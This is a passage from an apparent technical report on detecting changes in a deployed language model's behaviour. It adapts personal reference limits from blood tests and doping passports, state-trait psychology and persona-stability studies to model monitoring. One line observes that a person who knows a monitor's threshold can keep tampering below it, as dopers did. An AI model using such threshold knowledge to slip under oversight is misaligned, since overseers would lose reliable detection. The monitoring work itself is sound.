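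A monitor who compared the two days would usually catch the 9-point fall from 38% to 29%. Because either day's measurement could be a few points off by chance, comparing one healthy day with one faulty day raises an alarm about 81% of the time.

A longer record helps. Coskun recommends a personalized reference interval, which compares the new result with the average of $n$ earlier ones. The average of $n$ results has only $1/n$ of the variance of a single result, so the threshold becomes

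$$Z \times \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}} \times \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_I^2}$$

With $n = 1$ this is the reference change value again. With 30 earlier days, the threshold for the hedging model falls to about 4.5 points:

| Earlier days | Threshold, 5% false alarms | Chance of an alarm on the first faulty day | Threshold, 1% false alarms | Chance of an alarm on the first faulty day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
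| 1 | 6.2 | 81% | 8.2 | 60% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 96% | 6.3 | 86% |
| 30 | 4.5 | 98% | 5.9 | 92% |

Most of the gain comes in the first five days. Even an endless record would not bring the 5% threshold below 4.4, because today's result is still a single uncertain measurement. A long record helps more when the monitor can tolerate few false alarms.

The table assumes the monitor already knows how much the model varies. If the monitor has to estimate this from the same few days, the multiplier is larger to allow for error in the estimate. For 30 results it is 2.04 instead of 1.96, a difference Coskun considers small enough to ignore. For five results it is 2.78, which would raise the five-day threshold from 4.8 to 6.8 points.

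The formula also fails near 0% and 100%. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained in the Arctic test, so a monitor who entered a standard deviation of zero would get a threshold of zero and treat the first abstention as a fault. Rates this extreme need a method for counting rare events.

### The Athlete Biological Passport

Sports authorities have used personal limits since 2008, in some cases to end careers. Endurance athletes can cheat by raising the number of red cells in their blood, which then carries more oxygen. They use transfusions or inject erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that stimulates red cell production. Authorities used to look for this with fixed limits, such as a hematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) of 50% for men. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) reports that 10.4% of elite male rowers naturally have values above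 51%. Athletes with low natural values could dope and adjust their doses to stay just under the limit.

The International Cycling Union introduced the passport in 2008, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) extended it to other sports. It now has separate modules for blood, steroids and growth hormone, as the International Testing Agency's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) sets out. The blood module has two main measurements. One is hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. The other is the OFF-score, which combines hemoglobin in grams per liter with the percentage of red cells that are newly made:

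$$\text{OFF-score} = \text{hemoglobin} - 60\sqrt{\text{new red cells (\%)}}$$

An athlete with 142 grams of hemoglobin per liter of blood and 1.2% new red cells scores about 76. After a transfusion, or after a course of EPO ends, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones. Hemoglobin is then high and the percentage of new cells is low, and both raise the score.

For an athlete's first sample, the software uses only population limits, adjusted for characteristics such as sex, age, type of sport and exposure to altitude. After each further sample, it calculates new limits that depend more on the athlete's own results and less on the population. This Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible set points, taken from the population, and revises it as results arrive.

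Røys and colleagues use a closely related calculation that fits in two lines. The expected next result is

$$\hat{Y} = \mu_{pop} + B_n(\bar{x}_n - \mu_{pop}), \qquad B_n = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_I^2/n}$$

Here $\mu_{pop}$ is the population mean, $\bar{x}_n$ is the average of the individual's $n$ earlier results, $\sigma_G$ is the between-person standard deviation, and $\sigma_I$ now includes measurement error. The weight $B_n$ is 0 when there is no history and approaches 1 as results accumulate. For the hedging model, the variance across models is $10^2 = 100$, of which 5 comes from the model's own fluctuation and measurement, leaving 95 for real differences between models. If its earlier days average 38%, the limits develop like this:

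| Earlier days | Expected rate | Limits, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 0% to 34.6% |
| 1 | 36.9% | 30.7% to 43.0% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 33.0% to 42.6% |
| 30 | 38.0% | 33.5% to 42.4% |

After one day at 38%, the formula predicts slightly less than 38% for the next, because an extreme first reading is often partly luck and the next one tends to be closer to the average. This correction for regression toward the mean is right on average, but it makes a fault harder to detect when the fault makes an unusual model more ordinary. For example, a fall to 31% on the second day would exceed the reference change value but stay within these limits. By the thirtieth day, the correction has little effect.

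Røys and colleagues tested their method on 30 healthy volunteers who gave blood weekly for ten weeks. Population ranges repeatedly flagged the same healthy people, those with naturally high or low set points, while personal limits spread the false alarms more evenly. The personal limits weren't always well calibrated. With settings derived from hospital records, they were too wide for albumin, flagging only 0.3% of results instead of the intended 5%. With settings from the volunteers' own study, they flagged 16.4% of cortisol results. The researchers suspect this is because some people's cortisol fluctuates much more than others', while the method assumes that everyone's fluctuates equally. Two models with the same average hedging rate could also fluctuate by different amounts, so a monitor should measure each model's variability separately.

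### From a flag to a finding

The passport software flags a single value outside limits set at 99% specificity, so at most one result in a hundred from a clean athlete should fall outside them. It also checks the last two to five values together at 99.9% specificity, which can detect a run of results that is more suspicious than any one of them.

Even at 99%, false flags accumulate. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *WA v Chepkwony* (2026), a passport case against a distance runner, concerns 17 blood samples taken over more than two years. A clean athlete who gives that many samples has about a 16% chance of at least one false flag on a single measurement, if the errors are independent. A flag therefore only opens an inquiry. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* (Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues, 2021) explains that the case goes forward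 only if three independent experts, who also see the athlete's travel and competition records, all agree that doping is the likely explanation. WADA's 2027 rules keep this review. The unit that manages the passports can also consult an expert about an odd pattern even when every value is within limits.

The experts' main job is to rule out innocent causes. At altitude the body makes more red cells, as it does with EPO. Hard training lowers hemoglobin concentration because it increases the volume of plasma, the liquid part of blood, which dilutes the red cells. Astolfi and colleagues took monthly samples from ten elite cyclists for a year. Hemoglobin was lower after five days of heavy training, but the training load over the previous six weeks had no significant effect. One cyclist's hemoglobin concentration fell by 17.6% between December and June, while the total amount of hemoglobin in his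 body rose slightly between January and June.

None of the 120 samples in the study triggered a flag, and Astolfi and colleagues conclude that the limits seem wide enough to allow for training. The evidence for this is thin, because even with a false flag rate of 1% per sample, 120 clean samples would produce no flags about 30% of the time.

Authorities also try to keep variation unrelated to doping out of the samples. All laboratories use the same type of analyzer, and athletes must rest before giving blood. WADA cut the waiting time after exercise from two hours to one hour in April 2026, according to Sport Resolutions (2026).

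### Small doses

Limits wide enough to avoid flagging clean athletes also let some careful dopers go undetected. The passport works well against large doses. In the trial reported in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, it identified 91.3% of the cyclists who had received EPO. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* describes another study, in which ten athletes received small doses twice a week for eight weeks and the passport detected none of them. That team took no samples after the injections stopped, so it may have missed the most revealing period. Small doses can also hide a blood transfusion, because they restore the supply of new red cells that the transfusion suppresses.

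The passport has the same weakness in detecting transfusions. Andersen, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection*, cite their earlier finding that about 130 milliliters of red cells are enough to improve a trained person's time-trial performance. At 99% specificity, the passport detected only 29% of these small transfusions. They also cite a study of larger transfusions in which the passport alone detected 20% of the cyclists, while an expert who examined a whole season of results without knowing who had doped detected 80%. The record contained evidence of doping that the limits on individual values often missed.

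Small changes in the hedging model are similarly hard to detect. If a fault lowers its rate by 3 points instead of 9, a monitor with 30 earlier days of data will raise an alarm on only about a quarter of the faulty days. Someone who tampers with a model and knows the monitor's threshold can keep the change that small, as athletes did.

The passport's record in practice is mixed. Krumm, Botrè and colleagues (2022), in *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, count more than 180 rule violations since it began. In Norway, Bækken, Holden and colleagues found in *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples* (2022) that 5,516 samples from 830 athletes had led to no violations based on the blood passport alone. That could mean that Norwegian athletes were clean, that they doped within their limits, or that officials used the passport mostly to decide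 whom to test by other methods. In the endurance sports, 44% of the athletes had also given only one sample, so the software could judge them only against population limits.

### A model with no history

A newly deployed model is in the same position as those athletes, so it makes sense to start as the passport does, with wide limits based on other models that narrow as the model's own results come in. Comparing it with other models early on also gives some protection against a model that is faulty from launch, but this protection is weak for a model like the one at 38%, because a monitor can't yet distinguish a quirk from a fault.

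The choice of population matters most in this period. Just as the passport compares a young female sprinter with a narrower group than all athletes, a monitor can compare a new Claude model with other Claude models rather than with all language models. In the Arctic test, a new Claude model that abstained 40% of the time would have been unusual among the Gemini models but ordinary among the three Claude models. Three models are a very small sample, though, and a developer may deliberately change a habit between versions, so limits based on the model's own record should quickly replace these population limits.

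The body regulates many of the substances in blood and pulls them back when they stray, a process called homeostasis. A language model has nothing that pulls its hedging rate back to 38%, but the statistics don't require such regulation. According to *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules*, a set point need not be under strict homeostatic control, as long as repeated results have a stable mean. An unchanged model should meet that condition if the monitor keeps sending the same probes.

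The lack of homeostasis has two consequences. First, a model's variation depends on its servers, traffic and settings, so a figure from one endpoint may be wrong for another. A laboratory can look up within-person variation in a published database because it is broadly similar across human populations. Second, if someone edits a model's system prompt, its behavior will not drift back to normal as an athlete's blood does after a transfusion. The new rate persists until someone changes the system again, so the monitor can repeat a suspicious measurement within minutes and again the next day. Intermittent faults, such as the misrouting of a few Claude requests in 2025, are an exception.

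The greatest advantage of monitoring a model rather than a patient is that a monitor can collect thousands of answers in an afternoon. Coskun notes that a healthy person rarely has more than 30 results for any one test. Estimating a single dog's cortisol set point to within 10% would take 42 blood samples, which *Biological variation of baseline serum cortisol concentration in healthy dogs, part 2* calls impractical in most clinics.

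Thousands of answers from one afternoon can't replace 30 days of data, because they reduce measurement error but not day-to-day variation. If the hedging model's measurement error fell from 1 point to zero, its reference change value would drop only from 6.2 to 5.5 points. Collecting too few answers has a larger effect. With 100 a day, the value would be nearly 15 points, and the monitor would usually miss the fault.

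Samples taken close together also tend to resemble one another. Flatland and colleagues report that for various human blood tests, measured within-person variation grows with the time between samples, up to four or five days, and then levels off. A model's answers collected within the same hour may come from the same servers under the same load, so a baseline built from them would make the model look steadier than it is. An ordinary busy Monday could then trigger a false alarm. A good baseline includes probes from different hours and days of the week.

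The monitor can also detect changes too small to show up in a single result by averaging results over several days. If the days are independent, comparing the average for the ten days after a suspected change with the average for the 30 days before lowers the hedging model's threshold to about 1.6 points. A 3-point fall would then trigger an alarm about 96% of the time, but with a ten-day delay. If the monitor keeps adding new results to the baseline, a slow drift can become part of the baseline, which is a problem for methods that watch a continuous stream.

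When a result exceeds the threshold, laboratories check their own work before concluding that the patient has changed. Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues (2019), in *Post-analytical laboratory work*, recommend that Croatian laboratories review the patient's clinical information, retest the new sample and the old one if they still have it, look for labeling errors, and finally check the analyzer. A monitor can similarly look for an announced update, repeat the probes, and confirm which endpoint answered. It can also grade the stored answers again, which corresponds to retesting the old sample. If the grader is another language model, it can change too, just as an analyzer can. If last month's answers scored 38% at the time and score 29% now, the grader has changed and the hedging model may be fine.

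## Separating lasting traits from passing states

The blood-test formulas treat a person's ordinary fluctuations as noise around a set point, but psychologists often care about the fluctuations themselves. Someone who feels anxious before an exam really is anxious, even if they are calm for the rest of the year. Psychologists call the lasting part of behavior a trait and the part that depends on the present occasion or context a state. A monitor who finds a model hedging more than usual has to make the same distinction, because the cause may be this afternoon's server load or a new system prompt that will still be there next month.

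### Trait, state and error

Latent state-trait theory divides every score into three parts. Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, write the score on item $i$ at time $t$ as

$$Y_{it} = \xi_{it} + \zeta_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The trait $\xi$ is the average score a person would have across situations at that point in life. The state residual $\zeta$ is how far the present situation shifts their score from that average, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement error. The trait has a time index because it can change too. For this reason, Geiser, Steyer and colleagues built the current version of the theory on the idea of a "person-at-time-t" in *A theory of states and traits* (2015).

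The three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the score. Two coefficients give the shares that belong to trait and state, and reliability is their sum:

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{Var(\xi)}{Var(Y)}, \qquad \text{Occasion specificity} = \frac{Var(\zeta)}{Var(Y)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hedging score has a variance of 100 across many models and occasions. If 60 of that comes from lasting differences between models, 25 from passing states and 15 from error, consistency is 0.60, occasion specificity is 0.25 and reliability is 0.85. Published coefficients are not always comparable, because some researchers leave error out of the denominator. *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models* (Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman, 2016) does this, and by its definition the same score has a consistency of 60/85, or 0.71.

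A measure with low occasion specificity can still track fluctuations well. Nacke and Mayer define within-subject reliability as state variance divided by the sum of state and error variance, which is 25/40, or about 0.63, in the example. They point out that a thorough intelligence test will have low occasion specificity, because intelligence varies much more between people than within one person over time. The test may still record the small fluctuations accurately because its error is small.

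Separating state from error takes at least two measures on each occasion. If a monitor has one hedging score per day and today's is high, the model may really be hedging more, or the score may be high by chance. With two sets of probes, a real state raises both scores and error usually doesn't. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* (Heo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a statistical model with one indicator per occasion underestimated reliability by about half when situations had a large effect. A model with two indicators was off by less than 1%.

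The calculation needs only covariances, which measure how much two scores rise and fall together. In the invented example, two probe sets given on the same day share both trait and state, and their covariance across models is 85. Sets given on different days share only the trait, and their covariance is 60. The difference, 25, is the state variance, and the remaining 15 points of variance are error. *Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* applies this method to a test of self-control by splitting the trials into halves, and cites evidence that the method gives nearly unbiased estimates with as few as ten people.

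The shares of variance due to traits and states can differ greatly between behaviors of the same people. Hochstrasser, Studerus and colleagues (2022), in *Latent state-trait structure of BPRS subscales*, followed 327 people who had a first psychotic episode or a high risk of one, with five assessments over a year. On average, trait differences explained 81.1% of the variance in negative symptoms such as emotional withdrawal, but only 13.2% of the variance in excitement. A single visit is therefore a much better guide to how withdrawn a patient usually is than to how excitable. The trait share for positive symptoms such as hallucinations also rose over time, from 53.9% at the first visit to 98.4% at nine months. Only 45% of the participants stayed for the whole year, though analyzing them alone gave similar results. A monitor for an AI model should likewise estimate the shares separately for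 hedging, flattery and verbosity.

### A trait as a distribution of states

For decades, personality psychologists argued about whether traits exist, since people behave so differently from one situation to the next. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, concluded that both sides were right. The evidence comes from studies in which participants carry a small device for a few weeks and rate their current behavior several times a day, from 1 to 7, on traits such as extraversion. A typical person's ratings varied about as much as moods do, and more than people's averages differed from one another. Yet the correlation between people's averages in one week and their averages in another was typically about 0.9.

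The two findings fit together arithmetically. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that only 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary personality ratings lies between people. If that share is $r$ and the occasions are otherwise independent, averages of $n$ ratings correlate at

$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.25$ and five ratings a day for a week, this comes to 0.92, so the 35 ratings together are a much more reliable measure of a person than a single rating.

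Fleeson treats a trait as a distribution of states whose center stays stable while behavior varies around it. He and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed this into whole trait theory, which adds an account of what produces the states. The view suits language models well because each of their answers is a random draw from a distribution.

A model can also change while its average stays the same. Geiser and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary smoker whose mood averages 7 out of 10 both before and after he quits, but ranges from 5 to 8 before and from 2 to 10 afterward. They expected to find this pattern in 338 real smokers, but ratings of calm and contentment fluctuated less after quitting, whether people had received nicotine replacement or a placebo. A model that hedges 38% of the time every day has the same average as one that alternates between 20% and 56%, so a monitor has to track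 the spread as well.

### If-then patterns

Some of the variation around a person's average is predictable from the situation. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

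The researchers scored each child against the other children in the same situation, which removed the effect of situations that make everyone more aggressive and left the child's own pattern. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly and unremarkable when warned.

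The average correlation between a child's patterns in the two halves of the data was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. If traits were only overall levels, these patterns would be noise and the average correlation would be zero. Mischel and Shoda conclude that stable "if-then" patterns, such as "if an adult warns this child, then the child lashes out", are part of personality. The correlations are significant but modest, and the theory describes some children and some behaviors much better than others. But with only five situations per child, even a perfectly stable pattern would look somewhat unstable.

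An unchanged language model can also behave very differently in different contexts. Suppose a model hedges on 10% of programming questions and 60% of medical ones. If its traffic shifts from 80% programming and 20% medical to an even mix, its overall hedging rate rises from 20% to 35% even though the model hasn't changed. If the model then began hedging on 35% of both kinds of question, its overall rate on that even mix would stay at 35%, and a monitor tracking only the overall rate would miss a large change.

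Before Mischel and Shoda's group, researchers had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. The group first asked children and staff to describe campers they knew, and took the situations from the conditions people mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". For a model, "the user pushes back" or "the conversation is already very long" is probably a better context than "customer service", since a customer service conversation can include both.

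### How large a change is reliable

Psychotherapists need to know whether a patient's new score reflects improvement or an imprecise questionnaire. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed dividing the change by the spread that error alone would produce:

$$RC = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{S_{diff}}, \qquad S_{diff} = \sqrt{2S_E^2}, \qquad S_E = s\sqrt{1 - r}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation across people and $r$ is the reliability of the test. If the patient hasn't changed, this reliable change index falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. In their example, a patient goes from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a retest reliability of 0.80. $S_{diff}$ is 4.74, so the index is 3.16 and the change is reliable.

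Jacobson and Truax ask separately whether the patient has reached the normal range. Untreated patients in the example average 40 and healthy people 60, so the halfway point is 50. At 47.5, the patient has reliably improved but is still closer to the untreated group. In a model with an unusual persona, a fault can even move behavior toward the normal range, as when the hedging model's rate fell from 38% to 29%.

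The threshold depends heavily on which reliability goes into the formula. In the hedging example, a reliability of 0.85 gives

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 10 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.85} \approx 10.7 \text{ points}$$

Scores from two different days correlate less strongly, because states differ from day to day and only the trait carries over. This correlation, the retest stability, is 0.60, and using it in the index raises the threshold to about 17.5 points. The index is then equivalent to the reference change value, because $s^2(1 - r)$ equals the state variance plus the error variance.

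| Figure used for $r$ | What counts as noise | Threshold | Alarms when only ordinary states differ | Alarms after a lasting 15-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Error | 10.7 | 23% | 69% |
| 0.60 | Error and states | 17.5 | 5% | 39% |

Both thresholds are correct, but for different purposes. With 0.85, a 12-point difference counts as change even if the model was only in two different ordinary states, because it did behave differently on the two days. This is useful for checking a complaint about one particular afternoon, but in routine monitoring it would raise a false alarm in nearly a quarter of comparisons, so 0.60 is the better choice there. A monitor who wants more than 39% power has to average over occasions. Comparing five days before with five days after lowers the 0.60 threshold to 7.8 points.

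Psychologists still disagree about which reliability figure to use. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, reports that Jacobson and Truax recommended retest reliability, but many later researchers used internal consistency, which measures how well the items in a test agree with one another. Internal consistency is convenient because it takes only one session, but for that reason it can't show how much people vary between sessions. The 0.85 in the example has the same limitation. Low retest stability doesn't necessarily mean that a test is defective. *Operational method of reliability and content-validity analysis* notes that a measure of something that depends strongly on the situation can be perfectly reliable and still correlate poorly with itself on another day.

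Retesting underestimates a test's reliability if people really change between the two tests. In a simulation in the supplement to *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* (2023), true scores moved between tests by about as much as the measurement error. The estimated reliability fell from 0.80 to 0.72, and the threshold for reliable change rose from 13.8 to 16.2 points. For a more precise test, the threshold rose further, from 5.5 to 10.4. A monitor would make the same mistake if it estimated a model's ordinary variation over a month in which the provider silently updated the model. It would count the update as normal variation and use wider limits from then on.

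According to the same supplement, flagged changes can look larger than they are. If the real change equals one $S_{diff}$, the index detects it only 17% of the time, and the detected changes appear on average about 2.5 times their real size, because a change this small passes the threshold only when chance exaggerates it. For the hedging score, a real shift of 9 points would typically appear as 22 when it triggered an alarm. The next measurement will usually show a smaller shift, which the monitor could mistake for a recovery.

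### Patients who were unusual to begin with

Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking, often caused by an infection, a drug or surgery. It is a passing but dangerous state, and doctors have to recognize it in patients who may already be confused because of dementia. A memory test can't determine whether such a patient has delirium, because a low score may be normal for them.

Sharon Inouye and colleagues published the Confusion Assessment Method in 1990 to help clinicians without psychiatric training diagnose delirium. It has four features:

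1. an acute change from the patient's usual mental state, or a fluctuating course
2. inattention
3. disorganized thinking
4. an altered level of consciousness, such as drowsiness or agitation

The Confusion Assessment Method indicates delirium if a patient's mental state has changed suddenly and fluctuates, and the patient is inattentive and has either disorganized thinking or an altered level of consciousness. A long-standing quirk can look like disorganized thinking, but it can't count as a sudden change. To judge whether there has been a sudden change, the clinician usually has to ask a relative or a nurse what the patient was like last week.

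In the original study of 56 patients, the method identified 94% to 100% of those whom psychiatrists judged delirious (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90% to 95% of the rest (its specificity). In 2008, Wei and colleagues pooled seven later studies with 1,071 patients and found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89%.

The method seems to miss more cases when patients also have dementia. In 2012 Morandi and colleagues reviewed nine studies of delirium tests. In one, where 85% of the patients had dementia, the Confusion Assessment Method had a specificity of at least 96% but a sensitivity of only 77%. The evidence is thin, because only 50 patients across the nine studies had both delirium and dementia. In 2014 Bellelli and colleagues reported a smaller drop in accuracy for the 4AT, a shorter test that also checks for acute change. Its ROC AUC was 0.92 in patients without dementia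 and 0.89 in patients with it.

Relatives can also supply a baseline when nobody recorded one. The Single Question in Delirium, which is put to a friend or relative, is "Do you think [patient's name] has been more confused lately?" In a 2010 study by Sands and colleagues, the question had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 71%, but these figures are very uncertain because the study had only 21 patients.

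For slower decline, doctors use the IQCODE, a questionnaire that asks someone who knows the patient well to compare the patient's memory and everyday thinking now with ten years ago. The informant rates each item from 1 (much improved) to 5 (much worse), so a person who was always forgetful should score around 3. For detecting dementia, Cochrane reviews found a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84% in the general population, and 91% and 66% in hospitals and specialist clinics. Anthony Jorm, who developed the questionnaire, reported in a 2004 review that education and earlier ability have little effect on the scores. The informant's depression or anxiety does affect them, as does the informant's relationship with the patient.

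Long-term users of a model can fill the same role, but their memories are unreliable in the same way. A frustrated user may remember last month's answers as better than they were, and a monitor that has stored those answers can check that memory against them.

Psychiatrists make a similar distinction over longer periods. Under the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, a personality disorder is a stable pattern that goes back at least to adolescence or early adulthood. Personality change due to another medical condition requires a lasting change from the person's earlier pattern and evidence that the illness caused it. If a 58-year-old man has been tactless and impulsive since he was 18, his behavior is a trait. The same behavior in a man of 58 who was considerate until last year should lead his doctor to consider a brain tumor or frontotemporal dementia, which often affects personality before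 memory.

The criteria for the behavioral form of frontotemporal dementia include disinhibition, apathy and loss of empathy, all of which some healthy people show throughout their lives. The patient must also have deteriorated progressively, according to the doctor's observations or someone who knows the patient. In 2011, Rascovsky and colleagues tested these criteria on 137 patients whose diagnosis had been confirmed by examining brain tissue. The criteria for "possible" disease identified 86% of them, while the previous criteria identified 53%. These figures measure only sensitivity, so they can't show how often the criteria would mislabel someone who had always been odd.

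### When a baseline is no better than a norm

Concussion testing is the main counterexample to the idea that a personal baseline is always better. Many athletes take a computerized test of memory and reaction speed before the season so that doctors can compare those scores with their results after a blow to the head. In 2012 Schmidt and colleagues compared this approach with population norms in concussed college athletes. The athletes' own baselines identified 2.6 times as many impairments as the norms did on one test of reaction time, but the norms identified 7.6 times as many as the baselines did on a test of mental arithmetic. The two methods did about equally well on most other measures. The study couldn't show which of the extra impairments were real, but it gave little reason to think that baselines were generally worth collecting.

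A short calculation shows when a single baseline helps. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of scores across healthy athletes and $r$ the correlation between a healthy athlete's baseline and a later test. Judged against the norm, a healthy score is off by a standard deviation of $s$. Judged against the athlete's own baseline, the difference has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

This is smaller than $s$ only if $r$ is above 0.5. Below that, the error in the baseline adds more noise than the baseline removes.

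Concussion tests sometimes fall below that line. In a 2007 study, Broglio and colleagues retested healthy students after about 45 days and found reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.39 for ImPACT, a widely used test, though taking three test batteries in one sitting may have lowered the figures. A 2010 study by Schatz found higher values for athletes retested after two years, from 0.46 for verbal memory to 0.74 for processing speed. Even with those values, a doctor would do slightly better to judge verbal memory against norms and processing speed against the athlete's own baseline.

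The comparison assumes that the doctor subtracts the baseline without adjusting it. If the doctor first pulls the baseline toward the population average, as the passport calculations do, the standard deviation falls to $s\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, which is never worse than using the norm. But with $r = 0.39$, it is only 8% better than the norm.

Models probably differ enough in how often they hedge and refuse that comparing a model with its own baseline is much less noisy than comparing it with other models. In the earlier example of the model that hedges 38% of the time, $r$ is 0.95, and the difference from a single baseline day is less than a third as noisy as the comparison with other models. This advantage could disappear for a behavior on which most models are alike, such as the rate of spelling mistakes. A monitor should therefore check $r$ for each measurement before relying on a single baseline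 reading.

### A plan for measuring one model

To separate traits, states and contexts in a single model, a monitor can send the same probes in every context on every occasion. If it sent medical questions only on Mondays, nobody could tell whether a difference in the answers was due to the topic or the day.

For example, a monitor could write 40 questions that the model sometimes hedges on and sometimes answers plainly, and divide them into two similar sets so that it can distinguish a real state from measurement error. It would ask each question in five fixed contexts, such as alone, after a hostile message, and at the end of a long conversation. It would repeat the test on 12 occasions over four weeks, varying the hour and day, and collect three fresh answers to each question in each context every time, for a total of 7,200 answers.

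The averages for the five contexts form the model's if-then profile. To estimate the size of the model's ordinary shifts in state, the monitor measures how much the overall average varies between occasions and subtracts the variation expected from sampling error. On each later occasion, it repeats the probes and checks the overall level, the profile, and the spread across recent occasions.

Suppose that the model hedges on about 40% of the questions and that its ordinary states move all five contexts together, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each occasion produces 600 answers, so sampling error also has a standard deviation of 2 points. By the formulas above, a new overall rate then has to differ from the 12-occasion average by about 5.8 points to count as a change at the 5% level. A single context has only 120 answers, so its threshold is about 10 points. Subtracting the day's overall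 shift from the context's shift removes the shared state and lowers the threshold to about 8.2 points, which makes the profile more sensitive to a fault that affects only hostile conversations. But checking five contexts at the 5% level would produce a false alarm on roughly a fifth of the occasions when the model has not changed, so a single odd context is only a reason to repeat the probes.

This plan departs from standard latent state-trait theory, which estimates the trait share from differences between many people. A single model provides no such differences, so consistency and reliability are undefined and the monitor can't put $r$ into the reliable change index. Detecting change doesn't require either quantity, because the trait cancels when the monitor subtracts one occasion's score from another's. The supplement on the reliable change index includes the example of a boy named Mac,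 whose measured height goes from 98 to 99 centimeters. If someone measures Mac only once on each occasion, they need other children to estimate the measurement error. Measuring eight classmates twice each gives a threshold of 1.39 centimeters for detecting change, so Mac may not have grown. Measuring Mac five times on each occasion gives a threshold of 0.69 centimeters without any classmates.

With only one model, the monitor cannot determine whether the model's level is unusual, or whether the probes measure a habit on which models differ at all. Running the same plan on ten models would make it possible to determine both and to roughly estimate the missing coefficients, but it would require 72,000 answers instead of 7,200.

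## How stable the personas of language models are

A plan for measuring one model assumes that its behavior has a usual level while nobody changes the model. If its persona varied widely between conversations, or faded during one, a monitor would keep raising false alarms. Researchers have studied persona stability mostly because they want language models to play patients, students and survey respondents, but many of their results also apply to monitoring.

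### Repeating a test in fresh conversations

Early results suggested that personas were not very stable. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) gave several models psychological questionnaires twice. GPT-4's and Gemini's results were inconsistent on most of the questionnaires, although Llama 3's and GPT-4o's were fairly consistent. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that scores varied a lot when researchers repeated or reworded a test.

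More recent models have mostly done better. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or gave them no persona. Each model wrote an account of a workday and then filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Each model did this about 50 times for each version of the instructions, always in a new conversation. Three language models that couldn't see the instructions rated the accounts using the questionnaire's observer version. On a sample of 20 accounts, their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

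Across 3,473 conversations, the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% of the variance in observer ratings. About 7% came from differences between runs under identical conditions. The persona's shares are high partly because the personas are far apart, with average self-reports of 1.2 for the low persona and 29.0 for the high one.

In the condition without a persona, which is closer to what a monitor usually measures, Claude's self-reports had a standard deviation of 0.88 points and DeepSeek's had one of 6.28. By the formula for the reference change value, two of Claude's scores would have to differ by 2.4 points to count as a change, and two of DeepSeek's by 17.4 points, nearly half the scale.

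*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a similar contrast when 31 models answered a survey 20 times as each of the same 30 invented respondents. It measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every repeat gives the same result. DeepSeek V3.2, the version used in *Stable Personas*, came last at 0.52, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among four models at 0.93. Twenty-three models matched or exceeded the published figure of 0.78 for people.

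Repeating a test many times in one study can't show how stable a persona is over months. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites tests in which GPT-3.5 took a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) every two weeks for about four months, and its scores stayed stable. But the model was updated during that period, and the questionnaire may not have been sensitive to the change.

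### The same model in a different context

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, in which extra software manages a model's memory and steps. Under neutral conditions, five repeated trials gave nearly identical profiles. The researchers then told the systems that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just been through one of six life events, such as a divorce or losing a job.

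The maximum score for each personality trait is 60. Some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores rose by as much as 10 points in certain places, and some of Claude Sonnet 4's rose by more than 7 in a bar. GPT-4o-mini changed less, and its conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points. In AutoGen, an agent system running on GPT-4o-mini, that score fell by nearly 20. A baseline measured on a model alone may therefore be useless for a product built on that model.

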